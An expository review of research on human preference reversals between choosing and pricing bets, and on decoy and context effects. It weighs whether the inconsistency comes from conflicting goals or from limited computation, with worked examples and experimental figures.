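# Preference Reversals, Context Effects and Constructed Preferences: Inconsistent Choice from Limited Computation

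## What consistent preference requires, and two explanations of why people fail

Theories of rational choice assume that a person has preferences, meaning a ranking of her options, and that her choices follow it. For more than fifty years psychologists and economists have collected choices that fit no ranking. In one of the oldest examples, a person says she would rather play bet A than bet B, but then asks for more money to give up B than to give up A. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, traced this conflict to how people price a bet: they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, whereas choosing has no natural starting point.

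There are two competing explanations for this finding and others like it. The first is that a person has several conflicting goals, and the situation determines which one she acts on. The second is that she may have a single goal but can only estimate how well each option serves it, and the situation affects her estimates.

### Expected value, utility and coherence

Suppose bet A pays $10 with 90 per cent probability, and bet B pays $90 with 10 per cent probability. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible payments, each multiplied by its probability. Both bets have an expected value of $9 (0.9 × $10 for A and 0.1 × $90 for B), so over many plays they would earn about the same.

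People care about more than a bet's average payoff, and a utility function allows for that. It gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. In the standard theory, a bet's utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root, so each extra dollar matters a little less to her than the one before. Bet A has a utility of 0.9 × √10, or about 2.85, and bet B has a utility of 0.1 × √90, or about 0.95, so she chooses A. Her price for a bet should be the sure sum with the same utility, which is $8.10 for A and $0.90 for B.

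Her prices and her choice agree. Someone with a taste for long shots might have a utility function that ranks B first, but B would then come first in both tasks. No utility function can produce the pattern in the experiments, where a person chooses A even though she is indifferent between B and $15, and between A and $8. If she prefers $15 to $8, she should also prefer B to A.

Choices are coherent when they could all come from one stable ranking or one utility function. This is a weak requirement because it doesn't limit what a person may want. For example, a person can coherently prefer vanilla to chocolate or chocolate to vanilla.

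### Four requirements

Coherent preferences must meet several requirements that experimenters can test separately. The most familiar is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles that ran in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Some of them preferred the gamble with the larger prize in each neighboring pair, but preferred the last gamble to the first. A person with such a cycle might pay for a series of trades that brings her back to where she began, which is known as a money pump. But in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of several decades of experiments, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) judge reliable violations of transitivity to be fairly unusual, and point out that Tversky had picked participants who were already behaving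 inconsistently.

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking. A person who chooses A over B but puts a higher price on B seems to violate it, though intransitive preferences could produce the same contradiction, because the contradiction is derived from a chain of comparisons. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that the main cause is the change of procedure, and above all that people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. If each procedure gives its own ranking, it is hard to say which one is the person's preference, and Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist.

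Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports a study of two lung cancer treatments in which 18 per cent of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when they read survival rates, and 44 per cent did when they read the same statistics as death rates. Tversky and Kahneman regard description invariance as harder to give up than transitivity. Theorists have built serious accounts of choice that allow circular preferences, for instance because people anticipate regret, but nobody defends letting the choice of a cancer treatment depend on whether the statistics are given as survival or death rates.

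The fourth requirement, regularity, is that adding an option should never make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate a violation with laptops. A buyer hesitates between a heavy laptop with a 15-inch display and a light one with a 13-inch display. The shop then adds a third, which has the same 13-inch display as the light one but weighs half a pound more. Nobody has a reason to buy the third laptop, but adding it makes the light one more popular.

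### Regularity and independence

Regularity is easy to confuse with an older condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the relative standing of two options should not depend on what else is available. The strict version, due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the ratio of their choice probabilities to stay the same. If commuters choose the car twice as often as the bus when those are the only options, they must still choose it twice as often as the bus when other options are added. A weaker version requires only that the order of the two stay the same.

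Suppose 55 of every 100 commuters take a blue bus and 45 drive. The bus company then adds a red bus on the same route. The drivers keep driving, and the bus riders split, with 28 taking the blue bus and 27 the red. More commuters now drive than take the blue bus, so independence fails in both versions. Regularity holds, because neither of the original options gained commuters.

Now suppose that the light laptop has 60 buyers in a hundred and the heavy one 40, and that after the third machine arrives the figures are 65 and 30, with five people buying the newcomer. The order of the original two has survived, and regularity has failed. So the weak version of independence and regularity are separate conditions, as Rieskamp and colleagues stress, and neither implies the other. (Luce's strict version does imply regularity, since under it a newcomer takes customers from everyone in proportion.)

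Regularity is the more useful of the two for finding causes. Suppose a person's tastes fluctuate, and she always chooses what she likes best at that moment. A new option will be her favourite at some moments, but at all others she will choose what she would have chosen without it. Adding it therefore can't make her choose any existing option more often, so fluctuating tastes alone never violate regularity. Yet Rieskamp and colleagues count violations among the robust findings, in choices between gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates. The same reasoning rules out the simplest account of conflicting motives, in which each motive has a fixed probability of determining the choice. The added option must change either how the person evaluates the other options or which of her motives determines her choice.

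Some choices seem inconsistent only because the options are described incompletely. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. She may take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. If so, her choices are consistent, because she prefers good steak to chicken and chicken to bad steak.

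### Scatter and lean

People also contradict themselves when nothing about the problem has changed. In an experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, 53 participants made the same hundred choices between gambles in five sessions, for real money. On average they changed 11 per cent of their answers between the first session and the second, though the figure for individuals ranged from 1 to 21 per cent. Between the last two sessions they still changed 9 per cent on average.

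Random error of this sort shifts choices in both directions, while systematic inconsistency shifts them mainly in one. A participant who is equally likely to slip on any question will switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one about as often as she switches back. In the cancer study, the two groups had 217 and 336 members, so chance alone would produce a difference of a few percentage points. They differed by 26 points, in the direction the wording favoured. Tversky and Kahneman call departures like this "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

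If reversals go mostly in one direction, that is good evidence against pure noise, but noise alone can also produce this pattern. Suppose that everyone truly prefers bet A, and that people err in 10 per cent of their choices and 30 per cent of their prices. Then 27 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.3) will choose A and price B higher, while only 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7) will do the opposite, because pricing is the noisier task. But as long as people are right more often than wrong on both tasks, noise cannot make most people choose A and most people price B higher.

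Limited computation can cause systematic inconsistency as well as random error, so systematic inconsistency doesn't have to come from conflicting goals. For example, a person with only one goal will overprice long shots every time if she starts from the prize and adjusts too little for the chance of losing.

### Conflicting drives and limited computation

Drive conflict is competition within one agent between goals or motives that rank the options differently. Which one prevails depends on the situation. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk reminded participants of one of their social identities (for example, student or family member, or Chinese or American) before asking them to choose. Participants' choices shifted toward options that fit that identity. A natural reading is that each identity has its own ranking of the options, and that the reminder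 changed which ranking participants used.

The limited-computation explanation is that an agent has limited precision, attention, memory or computing time. The agent may sincerely pursue a single goal, but it evaluates the options imprecisely, or evaluates only some of them, and the situation affects which errors it makes. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe a "rationally imprecise" chooser, who weighs the effort of making her choices less random against the value of choosing well. In the simplest version, she picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(v/k), where v is the option's value and k measures how much effort precision takes. If two options differ in value by 1 and k is 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If k is 0.5, she picks it 88 per cent of the time.

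That simple form satisfies Luce's fixed ratios, and therefore regularity, so it cannot explain the laptop example. Steverson and colleagues relax the independence condition and link their chooser to normalization, a computation in the brain that scales each option's value by the values of the others. Limited precision can explain the harder findings only if the options interfere with one another in a similar way.

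### One pattern of choice, two causes

The laptop example shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the third laptop also has a slightly worse display, at 12 inches, and a buyer chooses the heavy laptop when two are available but the light one when all three are.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, model such a buyer as two "inner selves" who bargain. Here one self cares about weight and the other about the display. Each gives a laptop one point for every available laptop that it ranks lower, and the buyer takes the machine whose worse score is highest. With two laptops, each gets one point from one self and none from the other. That is a tie, and suppose that she settles ties by the size of the display, so she buys the heavy one. When the third machine arrives, the self that cares about weight gives the light laptop 2 points, the newcomer 1 and the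 heavy laptop 0. The self that cares about the display gives the heavy laptop 2, the light one 1 and the newcomer 0. The light laptop's worse score is now 1 and the others' is 0, so she buys the light one.

Now suppose the buyer has a single goal and ranks the heavy laptop first, the light one second and the newcomer last. When only the first two are available, she looks at both and buys the heavy one. When the newcomer is added, she doesn't have time to look at all three, so she looks only at the two light ones, which are easy to compare, and buys the better one. Her choice changes even though her ranking doesn't. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) presents a general theory of choosers like her. Its one condition on what they notice, which this buyer meets, is that removing an option a person overlooked doesn't change what she notices.

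So does a buyer with the opposite ranking, who likes the light laptop best but overlooked it until a similar machine drew her attention to that end of the shelf. Under this theory, we can infer from her purchases only that she prefers the light laptop to the similar one, not which of the original two suits her better.

Kalai and colleagues prove that with N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to account for any pattern of choices, provided that a different ranking may apply to each set. For models in which several goals combine into one decision, Ambrus and Rozen (2012), in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, show that, under a further technical assumption, at most five "reasons" are generically needed for each "mistake". Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that limited attention fits every possible pattern of choices among three options,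 but only three-eighths of the patterns among four. They also prove that one model of temptation permits exactly the same choices as a model in which a person has a single ranking and only the most salient items on offer affect which options she considers. Someone who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether that person gave in to a temptation or failed to notice something better.

Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires evidence about how people arrive at a choice. It also requires knowing whether an agent with one objective would still be incoherent if its only limitation were capacity.

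## Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

The conflict between choosing and pricing helps researchers study how people arrive at a choice, because they can change one step of the task at a time and see whether the conflict persists. Each pair of bets has one with a good chance of a modest win (the safer bet) and one with a poor chance of a large win (the long shot). Most of the evidence suggests that the conflict comes from the way people work out a price, rather than from people being cautious when they choose and greedy when they set prices.

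### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic built their pairs so that both bets had the same or nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the riskier one gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average.

In the largest of their three experiments, 173 male students chose between the bets in six such pairs and marked how strongly they preferred each choice. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet in turn and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but asked more for the long shot in 88 per cent of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, later asking more for the long shot. The opposite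 reversal (choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet) was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Indifference between the bets doesn't explain these reversals. Students rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the other bet higher and 3.06 if they didn't.

Sellers have a reason to ask for a lot, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried buying prices, the most that a person would pay to play. They analysed the answers of 66 students to 49 pairs of bets. Selling prices for the long shots had averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 students still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind. Utility theory can allow reversals with buying prices, because a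 person who has paid for a bet is poorer when she plays it, but it rules them out with selling prices, where they were more common.

The 49 pairs of bets varied enough to show which features affected choices and which affected prices. Students chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34 per cent of the time when the safer bet did. The losses made no such difference to prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated with the number of students who priced the long shot higher (0.55), but hardly at all with the number who chose the safer bet (−0.03).

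The remaining experiment used real money. Fourteen students came in one at a time, made each choice three times with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. To get honest selling prices, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. The participant names a price, and the experimenter draws a counteroffer at random. If the counteroffer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells at the counteroffer. Otherwise she plays the bet. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she gets, so exaggerating it can only lose her sales she would have wanted. Six of the 14 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one, and another five did so sometimes.

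### Could the reversals be mistakes?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers alone could produce these results. Suppose that a proportion p of true preferences favour the safer bet, and that people give the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. Someone can then choose the safer bet and price the long shot higher in two ways. She may truly prefer the safer bet and slip when pricing, or truly prefer the long shot and slip when choosing. The probability of this pattern is

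p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The other three combinations of choice and price have similar formulas, and together they can be used to calculate p from the observed frequencies. For the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common. In the largest experiment, however, 42.5 per cent of the answers were reversals of the predicted kind and 3.1 per cent were of the opposite kind.

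The error model can fit those figures more closely, but only if we assume that nearly everyone truly preferred the long shot and chose almost at random. That is hard to believe, because the students on average rated their preferences as strong.

In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz defend the error model for experiments with real stakes. They re-evaluated existing data and found that payments that reward honest prices make choices and prices more consistent overall. They conclude that, with such payments, a model of stable preferences plus random error fits the data as well as any model could. They make the same argument in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2012), which compares hypothetical gambles, gambles people play without being paid, and gambles with real payments.

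A perfect fit is weaker evidence here than it would be elsewhere. A table of two choices by two price orders contains only three independent proportions, and an error model of this kind has three free quantities (p, r and s), so it will fit exactly whenever a solution exists. Researchers have since run a harder test by asking the same person the same question several times.

### Starting from the prize

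Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation is that people price a bet by adjusting downward from the prize, which they don't have to do when choosing between bets. Someone choosing between two bets can compare their chances with each other and their prizes with each other. Someone pricing a single bet has to convert the chance of losing into a dollar deduction, with no precise way to do it. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that some people simply subtract a fixed sum from the prize, while others multiply the prize by the probability of winning and ignore what they could lose. In interviews afterwards, some participants mentioned only the probabilities when they discussed their choices and focused on the prize when they discussed their prices.

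Psychologists call this process anchoring and adjustment. It barely distorts the price of a safer bet. Suppose a person starts at the prize and always adjusts four-fifths of the way down to the expected value. For the $4 bet, the distance is 5 cents, so she sets a price of $3.96, which is 1 cent too high. For the $16 bet, the distance is $12.06, so she sets a price of $6.35, which is $2.41 too high. She will therefore price the $16 bet higher even if she would rather play the $4 bet.

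The explanation also predicts how people will price bets they would pay to avoid. They would naturally start from the amount to lose, so if they adjust too little, they will make the long shot, with its large loss, seem worse than it is. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and the players' own money. Forty-four people, seven of whom were dealers themselves, completed 53 games.

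With favourable bets, players who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher in 185 of 229 cases (81 per cent). Players who had chosen the long shot priced the safer bet higher in 10 per cent of cases. With unfavourable bets the pattern flipped, as predicted, and players who had chosen the long shot priced the safer bet higher in 85 of 112 cases (76 per cent).

The unfavourable bets rule out two other explanations, that players ask high prices out of a bargaining habit or because they would rather play than sell. Either tendency would have made the observed reversals less likely. The figure of 76 per cent is probably too high, though, because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly those in which the player had priced one bet positively and the other negatively. In most of those pairs the long shot had the positive price, contrary to the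 prediction.

### Economists and the payment procedure

Preference reversals challenge much of economic theory, which assumes that prices and choices express the same preferences. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the effect. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, and designed their experiments to rule out as many as they could. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) report in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that Grether and Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the reversals or at least greatly reduce them. The reversals persisted, and many later experimenters have found them easy to reproduce.

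A subtler objection was that the payment procedure, the method of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, relies on people obeying the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is a different condition from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. Many people violate it. Someone who names a price under this procedure is picking a compound gamble, because the random counteroffer determines whether she ends up with cash or with the bet. If she obeys the axiom, her best price is the sum she likes as much as the bet, but if she violates it, some other price may give her a compound gamble she likes better.

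Karni and Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that a person with transitive preferences could produce a reversal in this way. Holt (1986), in *Preference Reversals and the Independence Axiom*, raised a similar problem with the common practice of paying participants for one decision picked at random, which turns the whole session into one large gamble.

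Neither account explains why students reversed in the largest of the original experiments, where nobody paid them for their answers. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also obtained reversals under a payment rule with no counteroffer. They picked a pair of bets at random and gave the participant an equal chance of playing the bet she had chosen or the bet she had priced higher, so only the order of her prices mattered. Participants were still paid for a random decision, so this result doesn't fully answer Holt. But the researchers also found reversals between payments due at different dates, which involve no gamble.

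### Finding the faulty answer

When a person chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, those answers alone don't show whether the choice or the price is the source of the inconsistency. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman identified the source by setting a sure amount of money in advance for each pair of bets and asking participants to choose between that amount and each bet.

Suppose a participant chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.60 and the long shot at $6. She also chooses between each bet and a sure $3.85. If her prices are right, she should choose the long shot over the $3.85, and the $3.85 over the safer bet. There are four possible combinations of these two choices.

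| Long shot or sure amount? | Safer bet or sure amount? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Sure amount | Her prices fit these choices, but her three choices run in a circle | 10.0% |
| Sure amount | Sure amount | She overpriced the long shot | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet | 6.1% |
| Sure amount | Safer bet | She overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safer bet | 18.4% |

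The method can classify only reversals in which the sure amount fell between the two prices, so the shares refer to those. Overpricing of the long shot contributes to 84 per cent of them.

Regret theory can explain the circular cases. In this theory, people compare what they would get from one option with what they would have got from the other, and they give large differences disproportionate weight. In a choice between the long shot and $3.85, the largest difference is between $16 and $3.85, so a person who hates to miss the prize takes the long shot. In a choice between the safer bet and $3.85, the largest difference is between $3.85 and nothing, so she takes the cash. She may still prefer the safer bet when choosing between the two bets. Her prices would then be accurate, and the reversal would come from her circular preferences. On the 1990 figures, circular preferences of this kind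 can account for about a tenth of the reversals.

Loomes and Pogrebna have two reservations about those figures. Regret theory predicts a cycle only if the sure amount falls within a range that differs from person to person, so an amount fixed in advance will miss some people's cycles. And participants whose pay depends only on the order of their prices have no incentive to set each price accurately, so it is risky to say they overpriced anything.

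Random variation can also cause the opposite problem, by producing cycles that aren't in people's underlying preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example in which someone values two bets equally but is less consistent in her choices about the long shot. Offered a sure amount somewhat above that value, she takes the long shot over the cash 27 per cent of the time, and the cash over the safer bet 93 per cent of the time. If she is equally likely to choose either bet, the chance of a cycle in the direction of the usual reversal is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13 in 100. The chance of a cycle in the other direction is under 3 in 100. A researcher who tested a hundred such people once each would probably conclude that their preferences were circular.

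### Asking the same question many times

If preferences are probabilistic in this way, a bet's value to a person is the sure amount she would choose over the bet half the time. To estimate this value, Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 participants make the same choices repeatedly. The long shot gave a 25 per cent chance of £50 and the safer bet an 80 per cent chance of £12. Each participant chose eight times between the two bets, and four times between each bet and each whole-pound sum from £4 to £11. Participants also stated a value for each bet on four occasions by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention prices, buying or selling.

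When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices, reversals almost disappeared, with only 12 people reversing in the usual direction and one in the other. (A companion experiment with 101 people and a less extreme pair of bets gave a similar result, with ten reversals and no discrepancy above £1.50.) When they instead used the middle of each person's directly stated values, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. In 85 cases, a participant chose the safer bet all eight times but valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

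Those 85 people's reversals are a serious problem for the view that reversals are random errors around stable preferences. Each person made the same choice every time, and taking the median of several valuations should remove most of the noise in how they valued the bets. The reversals are also a problem for regret theory, which allows ordinary reversals but not ones this large.

The average value of the long shot was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when people stated it directly. For the safer bet, the figures were £8.18 and £8.87. These results strongly support the main finding of 1990, that people overprice long shots, but not the finding that they also underprice safer bets. Loomes and Pogrebna add that the term "overpricing" measures prices against choices, and they decline to say that choices reveal a person's true preference.

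Their data also conflict with the simplest version of anchoring. If people differed only in how far they adjust from the prize, those who gave high values to long shots should also have given high values to safer bets. But the rank correlation between the two values was only 0.28 for this pair, compared with 0.92 for two different long shots. People apparently value long shots in a consistent way, but they discount safer bets differently.

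Johnson and Busemeyer (2005), in *A Dynamic, Stochastic, Computational Model of Preference Reversal Phenomena*, had proposed a more detailed version. In their model, a person compares a sure amount with the bet, moves the amount up or down, and stops when she can no longer tell which she prefers. If she starts halfway between the bet's two payoffs, she starts at £25 for this long shot and at £6 for this safer bet. She tends to stop too early, so she values the long shot too high and the safer bet too low. But if people valued bets through a series of choices like this, those whose choices implied a high value for a bet should also have stated a high value for it. The correlations were only 0.31 for the safer bet and 0.17 for the long shot. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that valuing and choosing involve rather different mental processes, and they admit that they have no model of valuing.

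People may price the long shot higher partly because they are unsure what a bet is worth, and the long shot leaves them more room to err upward. Nobody can sensibly value a bet that pays £12 at more than £12, but a bet that pays £50 could conceivably be worth anything up to £50. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested this in 1986 and noted that the opposite reversal should appear if people answer in probabilities. Suppose people are asked what chance of winning £60 would be as good as a given bet. For a 70 per cent chance of £15, they can say anything up to 70 per cent without being obviously wrong, but for a 30 per cent chance of £40 they can only go up to 30 per cent. Butler and Loomes found some evidence in 2007 that people's uncertainty about their preferences varies as this account requires.

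### Why money counts for more in a price

Anchoring may be one instance of a more general tendency. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky propose in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* that a feature carries more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, which psychologists call scale compatibility. Features in other units require an extra mental step, which takes effort and introduces error, and the form of the question may also draw attention to the features that match it.

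They first tested the idea on a task that involves no preferences. They gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve large companies, its market value in 1986 and its rank by profit in 1987. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so their answers should have put the companies in the same order. But the 1986 market value had 64 per cent of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32 per cent in the rank predictions. When one company had the higher 1986 market value and another had the better profit rank, students predicting in dollars favoured the company with the higher market value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for students predicting ranks.

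This is some of the best evidence that reversals don't require conflicting motives. The students' only goal was to be accurate, with a $75 prize for the best predictions, yet the units they answered in still changed how they ranked the companies.

Participants might all have been anchoring on the number in the matching units, so Slovic and colleagues ran a version that didn't ask for a numerical answer. They showed 78 undergraduates pairs of imaginary students, one with the better grade in one course and the other with the better class rank in another. Half the participants said which student would get the higher grade in History, and half said which would get the higher rank. The first group picked the student with the better grade 56 per cent of the time, and the second group 49 per cent. So compatibility has a small effect even without an anchor. When participants had to predict an actual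 grade or rank, the corresponding figures were 58 and 42 per cent, which suggests that anchoring contributes too.

For bets, the hypothesis implies that reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money, because a price in dollars then matches neither feature of the bet. Slovic and colleagues tried prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, and the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The drop is large, but enough reversals remain that compatibility with money can't be the only cause.

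Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) had put the idea into a formula in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. A person scores a bet that pays X with probability P as

log P + a log X,

where a is the weight of money relative to probability, and it depends on the task. Take a 97 per cent chance of $4 and a 31 per cent chance of $16. The safer bet scores higher when log(0.97/0.31) is greater than a × log(16/4), which means when a is below about 0.82. Suppose that a is 0.7 when a person chooses and 0.9 when she sets a price. With natural logarithms, the safer bet wins the choice by 0.94 to 0.77, and the long shot wins the pricing by 1.32 to 1.22.

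The formula also shows why the inconsistency comes mostly from the long shot. A bet has the same score as a sure amount, for which P is 1, when that amount equals X × P^(1/a). When a rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the value of the long shot rises from $3.00 to $4.35, while that of the safer bet rises only from $3.83 to $3.87, because a probability close to 1 makes little difference whatever its weight.

However, the formula is too simple to fully explain pricing. The weight a would have to be about 0.74 for the safer bet and 1.38 for the long shot to reproduce the average values that Loomes and Pogrebna's participants stated. Averages can mislead when people differ as much as these participants did, but this is a wide gap for a weight that is supposed to depend only on the task.

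The formula also doesn't settle whether the cause is limited computation or drive conflict. Ranking bets by log P + a log X is the same as ranking them by P × X^a, which is expected utility with a particular attitude to risk, so choosing could bring out a cautious self and pricing a bolder one. The studies of market values and dinner prizes make that less plausible, because predicting a company's value doesn't involve an attitude to risk, and a bolder self should presumably be bold about dinners too.

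In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) argue that the weights stay the same and the rule for combining the features changes. On their account, people add the value of the prize to the value of the probability when they rate how attractive a bet is, and multiply the two when they price it. Suppose the probability and the prize are worth 0.9 and 0.2 for one bet, and 0.3 and 0.7 for another. People would then rate the first bet as more attractive (1.1 to 1.0) but price the second higher (0.21 to 0.18).

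These reversals persisted when 24 students could gain by ranking the bets the same way in every task. But to explain direct comparisons between two bets, Mellers and colleagues had to assume that a feature gets more weight the more the bets differ on it. Their account therefore needs changing weights to explain why choices disagree with prices, but not why ratings do.

### Where people look

All of these theories are about how people use information, so researchers have tried to observe that more directly. In *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals*, Schkade and Johnson (1989) used a computer to track how participants searched for information about the bets. People took much less time to choose than to price, and when choosing they often compared the two bets directly. In a second experiment, on reversals between prices and ratings, they changed the starting point of people's answers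 and reversals became less common, as one would expect if starting points help cause them.

In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) recorded eye movements while 24 participants made 100 choices and set 100 prices, with one answer played for real money. In 37 per cent of the pairs with matched expected values, a participant chose the safer bet both times and then priced the riskier one higher. The opposite pattern occurred in fewer than 1 per cent. When choosing, participants looked at a bet's probability 4.3 times on average and at its amount 3.9 times. When pricing, they looked at the amount 6.7 times and at the probability 6.1 times.

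Kim and colleagues also estimated the weight of money at 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. Those values lie on either side of 0.82, so the formula predicts a reversal for the $4 and $16 bets above.

The shift in attention is modest and doesn't match the weights exactly. When people set prices, they gave money and probability almost equal weight but looked more at the money. Where each person looked did not predict how often they reversed, though 24 people are too few to rule out a connection. The recordings also can't show whether looking at the amount makes it count for more, or whether people look at it because they have already decided that it counts. Kim and colleagues suggest forcing people to look equally at the amount and the probability.

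Johnson, Payne and Bettman (1988), in *Information Displays and Preference Reversals*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They made the probabilities harder to use by writing them as fractions such as 399/456. Reversals became more common, even though the chances and people's reasons for wanting to win had not changed.

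## How an added option changes the choice between two others

A person's choice between two options can also depend on what else is available, even when the question stays the same. Psychologists have studied three such context effects, including the one in the laptop example. Two gambles from a 1991 experiment by Douglas Wedell can illustrate all three. The safer gamble gives an 83 per cent chance of $12, and the riskier one gives a 67 per cent chance of $15. Their expected values are nearly equal, at $9.96 and $10.05.

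### Where the new option lies

On a graph with the chance of winning on the horizontal axis and the prize on the vertical axis, the safer gamble lies further to the right and the riskier one higher up.

A third gamble offers a 78 per cent chance of $10. It lies below and to the left of the safer gamble, which "dominates" it by being better on both attributes. The riskier gamble doesn't dominate it, because the third gamble offers a better chance of winning. As with the third laptop, adding this gamble makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, which is called the attraction effect. The safer gamble is the target, the riskier one is the competitor, and the third is the decoy. Using a 62 per cent chance of $13 as the decoy instead reverses the roles of target and competitor, because only the riskier gamble dominates it.

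In the compromise effect, the new option is more extreme than either of the others. Adding a 51 per cent chance of $18 makes the 67 per cent gamble the middle option, and people then choose it more often relative to the 83 per cent gamble. In the similarity effect, the new option is close to one of the originals and about as good. If the new option is an 82 per cent chance of $12.20, most of the people who choose it would otherwise have chosen the safer gamble, so the riskier gamble becomes more popular relative to the safer one.

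| Effect | Added gamble | Original gamble that gains ground | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 78% chance of $10 | Safer | Independence, and usually regularity |
| Compromise | 51% chance of $18 | Riskier | Independence, and sometimes regularity |
| Similarity | 82% chance of $12.20 | Riskier | Independence only |

The last column depends on how many customers choose the new option. A near-copy, like the red bus, changes the relative shares of the original two options without adding customers to either. An extreme option can do the same, but if few customers choose it, the middle option's total share may rise. Almost no one chooses an attraction decoy, so when the target becomes more popular relative to the competitor, its total share usually rises too.

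### Decoys in the laboratory

Around 1980 most theories of choice assumed regularity, and experiments had supported it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, pointed out that those experiments had mostly left out dominated options. They asked 153 business students to choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. In one problem, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third six-pack, which cost $1.80 and was rated only 40.

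Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, with increases ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and students chose the decoys only 2 per cent of the time. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from the same sets without the decoys. Among these students, the target's share was only 3 points higher with the decoy than without it, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers. In 109 cases, a student chose the target in one session and the competitor in the other, and in 63 per cent of these the student chose the target when the decoy was present.

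Huber and colleagues varied the position of the decoy to compare several explanations. One was that the decoy changes how large a difference seems. The two original beers are 20 quality points apart, but a decoy rated 40 stretches the range to 30 points, which might make the competitor's advantage look smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should work even better. But both kinds of decoy gave the target an average gain of 13 points, so a wider range can't be the full explanation. Decoys did worse when they fell short of the target on its better attribute. A decoy that equalled the target on its weaker attribute but fell between the two options on the other (for beer, a rating of 50 and a price of $2.20) produced a gain of only 4 points.

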